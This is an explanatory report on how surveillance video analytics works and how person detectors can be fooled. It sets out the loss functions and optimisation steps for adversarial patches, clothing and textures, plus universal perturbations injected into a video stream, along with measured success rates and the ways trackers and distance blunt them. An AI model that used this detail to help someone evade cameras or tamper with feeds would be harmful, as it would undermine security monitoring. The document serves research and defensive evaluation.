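# Fooling Video Surveillance AI, and What Real Camera Footage Does for Its Robustness

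## How does video analytics work, and what counts as fooling it?

Video analytics is software that automatically interprets camera streams and raises alerts or records events. Guidance from CPNI (2017), then the British government's adviser on protective security, describes a basic process in which the software looks for changes in a scene and triggers an alarm, which an operator investigates. The test standard for video analytics from IEC (2026), the international body for electrical standards, separates "core" capabilities, such as classifying an object or registering its direction of movement, from "complex" ones, such as detecting loitering, tailgating or an abandoned bag.

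Demand for video analytics comes mostly from having more cameras than people can watch. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial held around the Paris Olympics.

Video analytics software makes mistakes, and people can also cause mistakes on purpose. A common proposal is to train and test the software on recordings from working cameras. These recordings might help it handle rain, glare and unfamiliar camera angles without helping at all against someone trying to defeat it, so each claimed benefit needs separate evidence.

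### From lens to alert

The hardware consists of cameras, servers that store the video, and the operators' workstations. The neural networks run either on the servers or inside the cameras. Each frame passes through several stages between the scene and the operator, and each stage can degrade it.

The lens focuses light on a sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers. Dirt, poor focus and faulty pixels degrade the image at this stage, but distance often matters more. CPNI's rule for human viewers is that an intruder should fill at least 10% of the screen height for detection, and 50% for recognition. In a 1,920-by-1,080 frame, a person at 10% is 108 pixels tall. Many detectors first shrink the frame to 640 pixels across, which leaves that person 36 pixels tall. Owners also like to mount cameras high, out of reach of thieves and vandals, and the Comité d'évaluation notes that the resulting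 distance and angle reduce detail.

Next, automatic exposure sets the shutter time and the gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal). The camera in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) does this from the mean brightness of a region of the picture. Even when that mean is right, someone standing in front of a bright doorway can become a near-black silhouette. After dark, a long shutter time blurs a runner, and high gain adds noise, which can badly degrade small objects, as *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) points out. The camera's image processor then adjusts colour and brightness, and usually removes noise and sharpens edges. Its designers generally had human viewers in mind, so a setting that looks clean to a person may smooth away texture that a detector depends on.

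Raw video is too bulky to send or store, so an encoder compresses it, typically with the H.264 or H.265 standard. The encoder keeps an occasional complete picture, records mainly the changes for the frames in between, and discards fine detail that people barely notice. Engineers optimised these standards for visual quality, as *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) observes. In *BLUE*, a paper on compressing surveillance video, Baid, James and colleagues (2026) read earlier studies as showing that accuracy often holds steady under moderate compression and falls when compression becomes severe. Compression most affects the analysis of small objects, dim scenes and fast movement. A camera on a 4G link may also deliver too few frames per second for the analysis to work.

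The frame then goes to the detector, a neural network trained on labelled images to draw boxes around objects and give each box a class and a confidence score. It typically proposes many overlapping boxes, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster, and a confidence threshold removes the weak ones. If the threshold is 0.5, a box around a person that scores 0.48 is removed, and later stages receive no record of it. The detector can also put a box where there is nothing of interest or mislabel a real object.

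A tracker links detections across frames into the path of one person or object. A typical tracker predicts where each object will be next, matches that prediction to the closest new detection, and keeps an unmatched path alive for a short while in case the object reappears. Tracking is harder when people overlap or detections drop out, and *Smart Surveillance* (2024) examines trackers under both conditions. Keeping unmatched paths alive also matters for security. In their review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that hiding a person in a single frame may achieve little if the system recovers the identity over time. But a corrupted tracker can swap two people's identities or continue a false path while the detector still finds everyone.

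An alert rule then turns paths into events. For each camera, a technician has drawn zones on the picture and set limits, such as a number of people per square metre or one minute for an unattended suitcase. Because the zones are drawn on a flat image, the software can misjudge where people are. The Comité d'évaluation describes a person standing safely on a railway platform whose head and torso overlap the track in the image, so the software registers an intrusion on the rails. If the camera is knocked, the zones no longer line up with the scene, which causes both false alerts and missed events until a technician recalibrates it. Shadows, reflections, animals and branches moving in the wind also cause errors.

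Some newer systems add a vision-language model, which takes images and a written request and answers in words. Running the model on every frame takes a lot of computing power, so operators may give it only selected frames. Baid and colleagues warn that naive sampling can miss the decisive moment.

Finally, a human reviews the software's alerts. In the French systems, the operator saw what type of event the software had flagged but not which part of the picture had triggered the alert. The Paris transport operator RATP would have liked that part marked, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without a prompt. A reviewer can dismiss a real event or pass on a false one, and a mistaken gun alert that gets through can bring armed police to somebody holding a harmless object. Reviewers can't correct the software's misses, because they receive no alert for them.

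### Three causes of error

In a deliberate attack, someone chooses or builds an input to make the system err. The most technical version is an adversarial example, an input computed to cause an error. In surveillance, its best-known form is the adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern. But attackers do not have to compute anything. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages whose real attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. For a camera, the equivalent would be a hood, an umbrella or a route through an unlit corner.

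An unusual but innocent input is something rare that nobody arranged, such as a person carrying a shop mannequin, a spider on the lens, or a cleaner's bucket that the software flags as abandoned luggage.

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It tends to affect a whole stream for hours or months, whereas an occasional bucket affects one alert. For example, the camera may hang higher than those in the training set, snow may fall, or the picture may switch to infrared at night. Operators of critical infrastructure expect adequate performance around the clock, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, so their systems run in conditions that the training data may barely cover.

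These categories can overlap, as when a burglar exploits domain shift by waiting for heavy rain. The distinction is still useful because past performance predicts some kinds of failure better than others. If wind in the trees caused ten false alerts a day last month, it will probably cause about as many next month, and developers can collect those errors and retrain the model on them. An attacker looks for whatever still fails after the retraining. An error rate measured on ordinary days is therefore a reasonable forecast for similar days but a poor guide to how the system will perform against an attacker.

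### What an attacker knows and can touch

NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. With that knowledge, the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the confidence score and adjust the input step by step. This assumption favors the attacker, so testers use it to find out how bad the worst case is.

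A black-box attack doesn't use the model's internals. The attacker can send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs, and recent techniques often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also craft a white-box attack against a substitute model and use the result on the real target. This method, called transfer, relies on the fact that different models tend to share weaknesses. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its trained parameters.

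The query method seems hard to use against surveillance systems, since a passer-by cannot see their confidence scores. An attacker could more plausibly buy the same product and test against it at home, or develop the attack on a public detector and transfer it to the surveillance system.

The attacker also needs a way to get the input into the system. One way is to put an object in the scene, such as a garment or a sign. The object passes through the entire chain above, so it has to keep working across different distances, viewing angles and lighting, and despite the camera's limitations. The other way is to break into the camera, the network or the recorder and alter the video after capture, which gives the attacker control over individual pixels. But an attacker with that much access could instead replay earlier footage of an empty corridor, which would deceive the human reviewer as well.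 A better-trained detector offers no protection against a replay, and the defences are ordinary network security measures such as encryption and authentication.

Data poisoning corrupts a model before it goes into use, by planting chosen material in its training data. It is a concern for anyone who retrains a model on video of places open to the public.

Attackers also differ in their aims. Dela Cruz and colleagues list hiding a person or object, creating ghost detections that flood or distract operators, and breaking the link between a person and a track.

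### Measuring the errors

For any event, such as an abandoned bag, four outcomes are possible. If the bag is there, an alert is a true positive and no alert is a false negative, or miss. If there is no bag, an alert is a false positive and no alert is a true negative. The usual measures all come from counts of these outcomes or from the scores used to decide whether to send an alert.

| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
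|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real events that the system detects | Somebody has to find the missed events |
| Precision | Share of alerts that correspond to real events | Changes with how common the events are |
| Specificity | Share of event-free decisions that produce no alert | Can look superb while false alerts pile up |
| False alarm rate | Wrong alerts per camera per hour or day | Ignores misses |
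| AUC | Chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing | Ignores the chosen threshold and the rarity of events |

Staff can count false alerts because they appear on the operator's screen. To count misses, people must watch all the video and compare what they see with the software's alerts, and the Comité d'évaluation found that the French operators rarely had the means to do this. Staff at a site may therefore know the software's precision fairly well but have little idea of its recall.

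Sites also need a convention for what counts as a false positive. If a suitcase's owner is standing just outside the frame, the rule can trigger an alert as configured even though nobody abandoned anything. The committee separates technical false positives, where the software misread the scene, from operational ones, where it read the scene correctly but the alert was of no use. Two sites that classify these alerts differently will publish different precision figures for the same product.

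Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more real events. It also makes hiding easier, because an attacker doesn't have to lower their detection score as much to fall below the threshold.

Because real events are rare, operators are under strong pressure to raise the alert threshold. Suppose a site has 1,000 cameras, and the software decides every 10 seconds whether each one shows an event. That is 8,640 decisions per camera per day, or 8.64 million across the site. At a specificity of 99.99%, the software wrongly reports an event in one of every 10,000 event-free decisions, which gives about 864 false alerts a day, or one every 100 seconds. If two real events occur and recall is 90%, the site can expect 1.8 true alerts. Precision is then 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 864), or about 0.2%, so an operator would work through about 480 alerts for each real one.

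The general formula, with p for the share of decisions in which an event is really present, is:

precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

At this site, p is about 0.00000023. On a test set in which half the clips contain an event, p is 0.5, and the same model, with the same recall and specificity, reaches 99.99% precision. For even 50% precision at the site, specificity would need to be about 99.99998%.

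The example is simpler than a real system. Successive decisions about one camera are not independent, so a single shadow can set off alerts for an hour while hundreds of other cameras stay quiet. Systems also merge repeated alerts by setting a minimum delay between them, which was 30 seconds for RATP. *Smart Surveillance* notes that much stored surveillance video shows an empty scene, which should be easy to judge. These factors can greatly reduce the number of false alerts, but even a tenfold reduction would leave nearly 50 for each true one.

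### Where the video comes from

Deployment footage is video recorded by working cameras in ordinary use. It reflects the real lens, exposure control, encoder and mounting height, and over enough months it includes the local weather and lighting. People in it behave as they normally do. But by the arithmetic above, a year of video may contain almost none of the events that matter, and someone has to look through it and label it.

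Staged video solves that problem by having people act out the falls, intrusions and abandoned bags. The labels are reliable because the makers know what happened and when. But the video lacks anything the makers did not think of, and often lacks the crowds, clutter and bad weather of the real site. The French interior ministry chose its suppliers using image sets it had made for the purpose.

Web-collected video is plentiful and varied, but much of it is shot on phones at eye level, and people upload clips because something happened in them. A model trained on it therefore gets few long uneventful stretches and few views from a ceiling. Synthetic video is made with computer graphics. One example is MOTSynth, a pedestrian detection and tracking dataset used in *Inter-Feature-Map Differential Coding of Surveillance Video* (2024). The software that draws the pedestrians can also label them exactly,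 and it can repeat a rare event as often as needed. Synthetic video lacks the sensor noise, dirt and compression of a particular camera unless someone simulates them.

Developers can mix these sources, for instance by training a model on web images and then fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data) with deployment footage. However, hardly anyone walks past a working camera wearing a pattern computed to defeat it, so ordinary recordings include examples of rain and shadows but almost none of attacks. More hours of filming are unlikely to close this gap.

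## How can a printed pattern hide a person from a detector?

A pattern hides a person if it lowers the score of every box around that person below the detector's confidence threshold. An attacker with white-box access to the detector can compute such a pattern and print it.

### Why small changes add up

A neural network multiplies pixel values by learned numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how this addition helps an attacker. Suppose a simple model has one weight for each of n pixel values, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise the value wherever the weight is positive and lower it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the sum in the same direction. If the average size of a weight is m, the sum moves by:

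ε × m × n

The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the image, but n grows with it. A colour picture of 416 by 416 pixels, a common input size for detectors, contains 519,168 values. If the weights have size 0.01 and each value changes by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the sign of each change matching its weight, the sum moves by about 36. Each change is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.05, so random noise is a weak attack and a useful control in experiments.

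Real detectors have many layers, so an attacker can't read the right pixel changes directly from the weights. Instead, the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increased the error. With ε set to 0.25, this one step made a simple classifier of handwritten digits misclassify 99.9% of test images. The change was clearly visible, but people could still read the digits.

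Researchers disagree about why trained networks are so easy to fool. The sum above assumes that a network behaves linearly near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in regions where the network follows different linear functions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. Ordinary images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label but are brittle and mean nothing to a human. On that account, a model learns these patterns because they help it label ordinary images.

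A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can interfere with each other. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal numbers. Few features are active at once in a natural image, so they interfere little, but *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can activate combinations that natural data never produces. None of these theories is generally accepted, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). There may also be more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use brittle features of the data from attacks that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The first kind probably carries over to other models more readily.

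A patch covers only a small part of the picture, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like. Each layer of a detector combines information from neighbouring positions, so by the last layers a box's score depends on a wide area of the image. A strong enough signal from someone's chest can outweigh the evidence from their head and legs. The pattern may not even need to overlap an object to hide it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that makes a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch is.

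### How an attacker computes a patch

Training a detector uses gradient descent to adjust its weights and reduce its errors. Computing a patch also uses gradient descent, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to do this for people, who vary far more in appearance than the stop signs in earlier attacks.

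Their target was YOLOv2, a detector that processes the whole image in a single pass. It divides the image into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell, which makes 845 boxes for a 416-by-416 image. Each box comes with an object score (how likely it is to contain any object at all) and a score for each class, such as person or dog. The attack looks for the patch P that minimises:

L(P) = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

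**L_obj** is the highest object score in the image with the patch in place. It uses the highest score because a single remaining box is enough for a detection.

**L_nps** penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each patch pixel p, it takes the distance to the nearest colour c in a list C of printable colours, and adds these distances up:

L_nps = Σ_p min_{c∈C} |p − c|

**L_tv** penalises roughness. It compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right, so it is low for smooth patterns and high for speckled ones:

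L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √[(p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²]

The team chose α and β, the weights on the two penalties, by trial. Without the penalties, the optimiser could produce colours that change when printed, or fine speckle that a camera blurs away.

The patch starts as random pixels. In each round, the program runs the detector on a batch of photographs to find the people. It randomly rotates and rescales the patch, changes its brightness and contrast, adds noise, and pastes it at a fixed position relative to each person's box. It then runs the detector again, computes L, and works backwards through these steps to find how each patch pixel affected L. Finally, it nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers L.

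The random changes are there because a pattern tuned to one exact view usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the general method, which they call expectation over transformation. Applied to a patch, the objective becomes:

minimise over P: E_{x,t}[L_obj(x with t(P) pasted in)] + α · L_nps(P) + β · L_tv(P)

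Here x is a random photograph, t is a random change of position, scale, rotation or lighting, and E is the average over both. The program estimates the average from a few new samples in each round. Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, gave 16 another wrong label, and labelled 2 correctly.

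A pattern that has to work under a wider range of conditions generally has to change the object more, which helps explain why wearable patterns are so conspicuous. The attacker also has to guess which conditions to simulate, since nobody can simulate every physical effect, and the pattern may fail under conditions that were left out.

Thys and colleagues note that an attacker needs no human labels to make a patch, because the target detector supplies the bounding boxes. The attacker can therefore use any video, including video from the site under attack. They presumed that a patch made from a site's own footage would work better there than a generic one, but did not test this. If they are right, recordings that help an operator train a detector would also help an attacker who got hold of them.

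### What the first patches achieved

Thys and colleagues made three kinds of patch using Inria, a pedestrian detection dataset of about 900 photographs. One minimised the object score, one the score for the class "person", and one the product of the two. They pasted the patches into test photographs with the same random changes as in training and measured the detector's recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

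| Patch on each person | Recall left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the person score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Minimises the object score | 26.46% |

Recall is 100% on the unaltered photographs because the team treated YOLOv2's own detections in them as the correct answers. The noise patch, which shows the effect of simply covering part of a person, lowered recall by about 13 percentage points. The best computed patch lowered it by another 61 points, which is the better measure of the attack.

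The patch designed to lower the person score did little better than noise. Lowering that score tends to make the detector label the box as another class rather than remove it. One patch designed to minimise both scores came to look like a teddy bear, one of the classes YOLOv2 had learned.

The recall figures come from digitally altered photographs. For the physical test, the team filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it generally worked "quite well", without giving a success rate. Most failures in the test photographs occurred when the patch was away from the person's centre, the only position used during optimisation. The patches also worked poorly against detectors with a completely different architecture, such as Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them.

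### Folds in cloth and the angle of view

A flat board keeps its shape, but a shirt doesn't. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, put the pattern on clothing and added a model of how cloth deforms. They filmed someone moving in a shirt with a checkerboard print and located the corners of the squares in each frame. From the way these corners moved, they fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for how far each point of the cloth shifts between two frames:

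shift at (x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms move, stretch and slant the cloth as a flat sheet. The sum adds the bending, where rᵢ is the distance from the point to the i-th corner. The optimiser then averaged over these recorded deformations as well as the usual changes in scale, rotation and lighting. The team also replaced the penalty for unprintable colours with a learned conversion from screen colours to printed ones.

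Against YOLOv2, the shirt hid its wearer in 74% of frames in digital tests and 57% in physical ones. Without the cloth model, those figures fell to 48% and 37%. A version of the earlier patch by Thys and colleagues, recomputed on the same training videos and printed on a shirt, reached 24% and 18%. Since all three designs were tested the same way, the cloth model probably accounts for much of the gain.

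The 57% is the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer. A five-second walk at 30 frames per second contains 150 frames, so the detector would still find the wearer in about 65 of them. Whether that is enough to trigger an alert depends on the tracker and the alert rule. Xu and colleagues also used a confidence threshold of 0.7, which makes hiding easier than the 0.4 used in the earlier work. Physical success was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. It was 32% when the wearer sat down and hid part of the print, and it dropped sharply once the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera.

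A shirt made for one of the study's two detectors succeeded against the other in only 10% to 13% of digital frames. An attacker who has both models can optimise a single pattern against both, giving extra weight to whichever detector is currently harder to fool. A pattern made this way succeeded in 53% of digital frames against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN.

Viewing angle called for a different kind of pattern, because when a person turns, the camera captures only a distorted piece of the patch, which may have no effect. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the "segment-missing" problem. Covering the garment with copies of a patch doesn't solve it, since the camera then captures fragments of several copies. The team measured this with average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over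 all confidence thresholds. A lower score means a stronger attack. The whole patch from Thys and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 1.000 to 0.352, but random cuts from a tiled version reduced it only to 0.827. A texture of random colours reduced it to 0.963.

Hu and colleagues therefore required every local piece of the texture to work by itself. They first trained a generator network that applies the same operations at every position, so it can produce a texture of any size with similar properties throughout. Then they searched for the most effective repeating unit. During the search they treated the unit's opposite edges as joined, so pieces cut across a join had to work too. Random cuts from the resulting texture reduced average precision to 0.362, almost as low as the intact patch did.

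In the physical test, three people turned slowly in front of a camera. Averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, a dress hid its wearer in 89.3% of frames, a T-shirt in 77.1% and a skirt in 28.7%, compared with 9.2% for clothing with random colours. Larger garments showed more of the texture. The success rate was close to 100% from the front and back, and lower from the side. But the camera was 1.38 metres above the ground and 2 metres away, unlike a typical surveillance camera. Transfer between detectors also "is not very good", according to the paper.

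### From single frames to high-mounted cameras

Printed patches led to a wider range of attacks. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe later ones that use whole outfits, patterns that blend into the scene, and heated or infrared-emitting objects for thermal cameras. Recent work on clothing has mostly tried to make attacks that work on chosen frames also work on continuous video. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, argue that textures optimised frame by frame fail over long recordings, so they optimise shirts, trousers and hats over entire walking sequences. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, add that later stages of a detector can compensate for a disturbance in an earlier one, so their patch attacks several stages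 together.

Surveillance cameras also view people from above, which distorts the pattern and hides part of it. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for this view. The attack wraps a texture around a 3D model of a clothed person, animates the model, and renders it from many camera positions against images from roadside cameras. The gradient can pass back through every step of the rendering to the texture, as it does with a flat patch.

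Their main addition is a term that rewards unbroken runs of missed frames. For each frame t in a sequence of T frames, they turn the detector's object score O_t into a number between 0 and 1:

S_t = σ(β · (τ − O_t))

Here τ is the detection threshold, β sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is a smooth step function. S_t is near 1 if the detector misses the person and near 0 if it finds them. The extra term is:

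L_serial = 1 − (Σ_t w_t S_t) / (Σ_t w_t)

The weight w_t grows with the number of consecutive misses just before frame t. In the simplest setting, the weight is 1 right after a detection and 6 after five misses in a row, so the optimiser penalises a detection most when it would end a long run of misses. Against a small version of the YOLOv5 detector, adding this term alone raised the overall success rate modestly, from 82.75% to 85.41%. The full method, which also uses more varied poses and hides the seams in the texture better, reached 89.85%.

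In simulated scenes, the texture worked against YOLOv2 in 89.71% of images. The patterns from the teams led by Thys, Xu and Hu worked in 40% to 53% of images in the same test, but none of those teams had designed for high cameras. When the simulated camera looked almost straight down, the texture's success rate fell to about 57% because the head and shoulders hid the torso.

Huang and colleagues ran physical tests with a surveillance camera mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. With a texture made against YOLOv5, the person's score fell below the 0.5 detection threshold in 392 of 525 images, or about 75%. YOLOv5 still detected a standing person 9% of the time and a walking person 36% of the time. They attribute the difference to moving limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and expose uncovered parts of the body. With an earlier texture from Hu and colleagues, the detection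 rates were 8% for standing and 53% for walking, so the newer texture was better only at hiding people who were walking.

Transfer to newer detectors was uneven. A texture made against YOLOv2 reduced recall to 63.81% on a small version of YOLOv8 (2023). On the equivalent version of YOLOv12 (2025), recall stayed at 92.38%, close to its level with much older patches. An attacker who guesses the wrong model may therefore achieve almost nothing, though this result is little evidence of how well a texture made directly against YOLOv12 would work. Published success rates for transfer to Faster R-CNN conflict. One comparison found a rate of about 79%, while another found at most 30% for textures made against any of the YOLO models.

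The later *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% at most angles around the wearer for clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage, while real camouflage had almost no effect on the detector.

### Altering the video stream

An attacker who can alter the video feed doesn't need a printed pattern and can instead add faint changes to every frame. Li, Neupane and colleagues studied this attack in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018). Their target, C3D, is a video classifier, which assigns an action to a 16-frame clip rather than drawing boxes in single frames. They assumed a white-box attacker who could intercept the stream or had installed malware that alters it before classification.

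The attacker has no time to compute a new pattern for each incoming clip, so the pattern has to be universal, meaning that it is computed in advance and works on video the attacker has never seen. It should also disrupt the recognition of only one kind of action. In a shop, the attacker might want the system to miss shoplifting but label everything else correctly, since a stream of absurd labels would alert the staff.

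Timing is a harder problem. A pattern for a 16-frame clip consists of 16 different layers, p₁ to p₁₆, one for each frame. If the classifier starts its clip three frames later than the attacker expected, it receives p₄ to p₁₆ followed by p₁ to p₃, and the attack may fail. Li and colleagues solved this by training on every possible starting point. With Roll(p, o) for the pattern shifted in a circle by o frames, and Q for the score that the classifier gives to a clip's true class, they minimised:

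Σ_o { λ · Σ_{target clips x} −log[1 − Q(x + Roll(p, o))] + Σ_{other clips x} −log Q(x + Roll(p, o)) }

The first part lowers the true score for the target action, and the second keeps it high for all others. λ sets the balance between doing damage and staying unnoticed. A generator network produced the pattern, under a limit small enough to keep it nearly invisible.

They tested the method on UCF-101, a collection of YouTube clips showing 101 human actions, with "applying lipstick" as the target. Averaged over all starting points, C3D mislabelled 84% of the target clips and still labelled 87.52% of the others correctly. A pattern trained for only one starting point did just as well when the timing matched, but its average over all starting points was 68.26%. With a universal pattern trained without the part of the objective that protects other actions, C3D mislabelled about as many target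 clips but labelled only 45.2% of the others correctly.

Repeating a single layer on every frame worked about as well on UCF-101, where the appearance of a scene often reveals the action. It worked less well on one of two hand gestures from a second dataset, a shaking hand, which the classifier has to recognise largely from its motion. In these experiments, the pattern was added directly to the clips that C3D received. An attacker on a working video link would usually have to compress the altered video again, which could weaken such a faint pattern.

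## Do these attacks work on real surveillance systems?

Some of these attacks probably work on real surveillance systems some of the time, but public tests on commercial systems are rare. In most published experiments, someone stood or walked near a camera, the attacker had chosen the detector, and the researchers scored the result one frame at a time. All of these conditions are different at a working site, usually to the attacker's disadvantage.

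A disguise designed in simulation can fail on a real person. Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs the Sim to Real Gap* describes a researcher who used simulations to design two disguises, one from duct tape and one from cardboard squares, but neither worked when photographed on a person. The simulations had left out how materials wrap, bend and cast shadows on a body. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), clothing tests in academic papers rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or the way the clothes were worn. Some later work is more careful, such as the tests with cameras mounted at 3 and 5 metres, but those also used public detectors rather than a commercial product.

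### Distance and resolution

A person who fills 10% of the screen height may be only 36 pixels tall when the frame reaches the detector. If that person is 1.75 metres tall, each pixel covers about 5 centimetres, and a print 40 centimetres wide covers about 8 pixels. Any detail smaller than about 10 centimetres blurs into its surroundings. An attacker can use larger shapes, but fewer of them fit on a shirt.

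In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), Cheng, Hu and colleagues found that earlier adversarial patterns commonly performed poorly at medium and long range, for two reasons. The simulated distant patterns did not look like real ones seen from far away, and changes that helped at one distance could hurt at another. When they corrected for both, their patterns worked in physical tests over a wide range of distances and against several detectors, so an attacker who plans for distance can recover some of the lost effectiveness.

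Distance also makes detectors miss people in ordinary clothes, which can make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose a detector finds 60% of plainly dressed people at the far end of a car park and 50% of people wearing a pattern. The pattern's success rate would be reported as 50%, but the detector misses 40% of people without it, so the pattern adds only 10 percentage points. A fair test needs to include people in ordinary clothes at the same distance.

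### Differences between cameras

Two cameras pointed at the same shirt produce different pixels because their image processing and compression differ. The picture changes more at night, when many surveillance cameras switch to monochrome and light the scene with near-infrared lamps. Dyes that contrast strongly in daylight may reflect near-infrared light about equally, so a colourful pattern can almost disappear.

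The REAP benchmark, which Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests patches under more realistic conditions than simple pasting. It contains more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. The team estimated the viewing angle and lighting of each sign so that software can add a patch as it would have appeared in the photograph. They concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, and that success in simpler simulations did not predict success under realistic conditions. REAP does not measure the further problems of putting a pattern on clothing, which is not rigid and flat like a traffic sign.

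In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks were unstable and hard to reproduce partly because their designers had ignored the camera. When optimising their own patch, they simulated the camera's image processing and adjusted the simulation's settings to weaken the patch as much as possible, so that the optimisation would produce a more robust pattern. The resulting patch hid people from detectors in images from two cameras and four smartphones.

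How much an attack's success rate falls depends on the camera and on whether the attacker prepared for it, so neither study gives a single correction for all published success rates. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support a strong claim about real use.

### Detectors the attacker has not seen

Some of the largest measured drops in success occur when an attack is used on a detector it wasn't designed for. The adversarial T-shirt, for example, hid its wearer from a second detector in at most 13% of digital frames. Optimising against several detectors at once helps, but success still depends on the target resembling one of them.

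Bill Swearingen, an American security professional who designs patterns under the name noRecognition, describes the same difficulty. "Beating a single model is a solved problem for me," he says in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He is now looking for one pattern that works on many models, and has run about 31.7 million digital tests in the search.

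Commercial detectors may be more familiar to attackers than their makers' secrecy suggests, because many developers start from a public design and fine-tune it. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that Swearingen also extracted detection models from camera hardware. An attacker with a copy of the model no longer depends on an attack transferring from a different model, at least until the vendor replaces the copied one.

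The security writer Bruce Schneier points out in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off his website so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it also makes them harder to test independently.

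### Why a tracker raises the bar

Because a tracker keeps an unmatched path alive for a while, hiding someone in most frames may not be enough. Take a five-second walk of 150 frames, and suppose the tracker drops a path after 30 misses in a row and begins a new path after three detections in a row, which are typical settings in public trackers. If each frame were an independent draw, the chances would be:

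| Frames in which the detector misses the person | Tracker loses a path it already has | Tracker begins a path for a new arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | Less than 0.001% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 47% | 12.5% |
| 98% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The 57% in the first row matches the physical success rate of the adversarial T-shirt from 2019. By this estimate, the shirt would almost never have made a tracker lose its wearer or prevented the tracker from starting a path. At 90%, the same tracker would fail often. Real misses come in longer runs than independent misses would, because someone who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. A 57% attack could therefore do better than the estimate in the table.

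The two right-hand columns matter for different alerts. To avoid an intrusion alert, the attacker must keep the tracker from ever starting a path. To avoid a loitering alert, breaking the path once may be enough. If the rule allows someone to stand in a doorway for 60 seconds, and the tracker loses them after 50 and assigns a new identity when it picks them up again, the timer restarts from zero. This can happen even though the person stayed in view and the detector may have found them in most of the frames.

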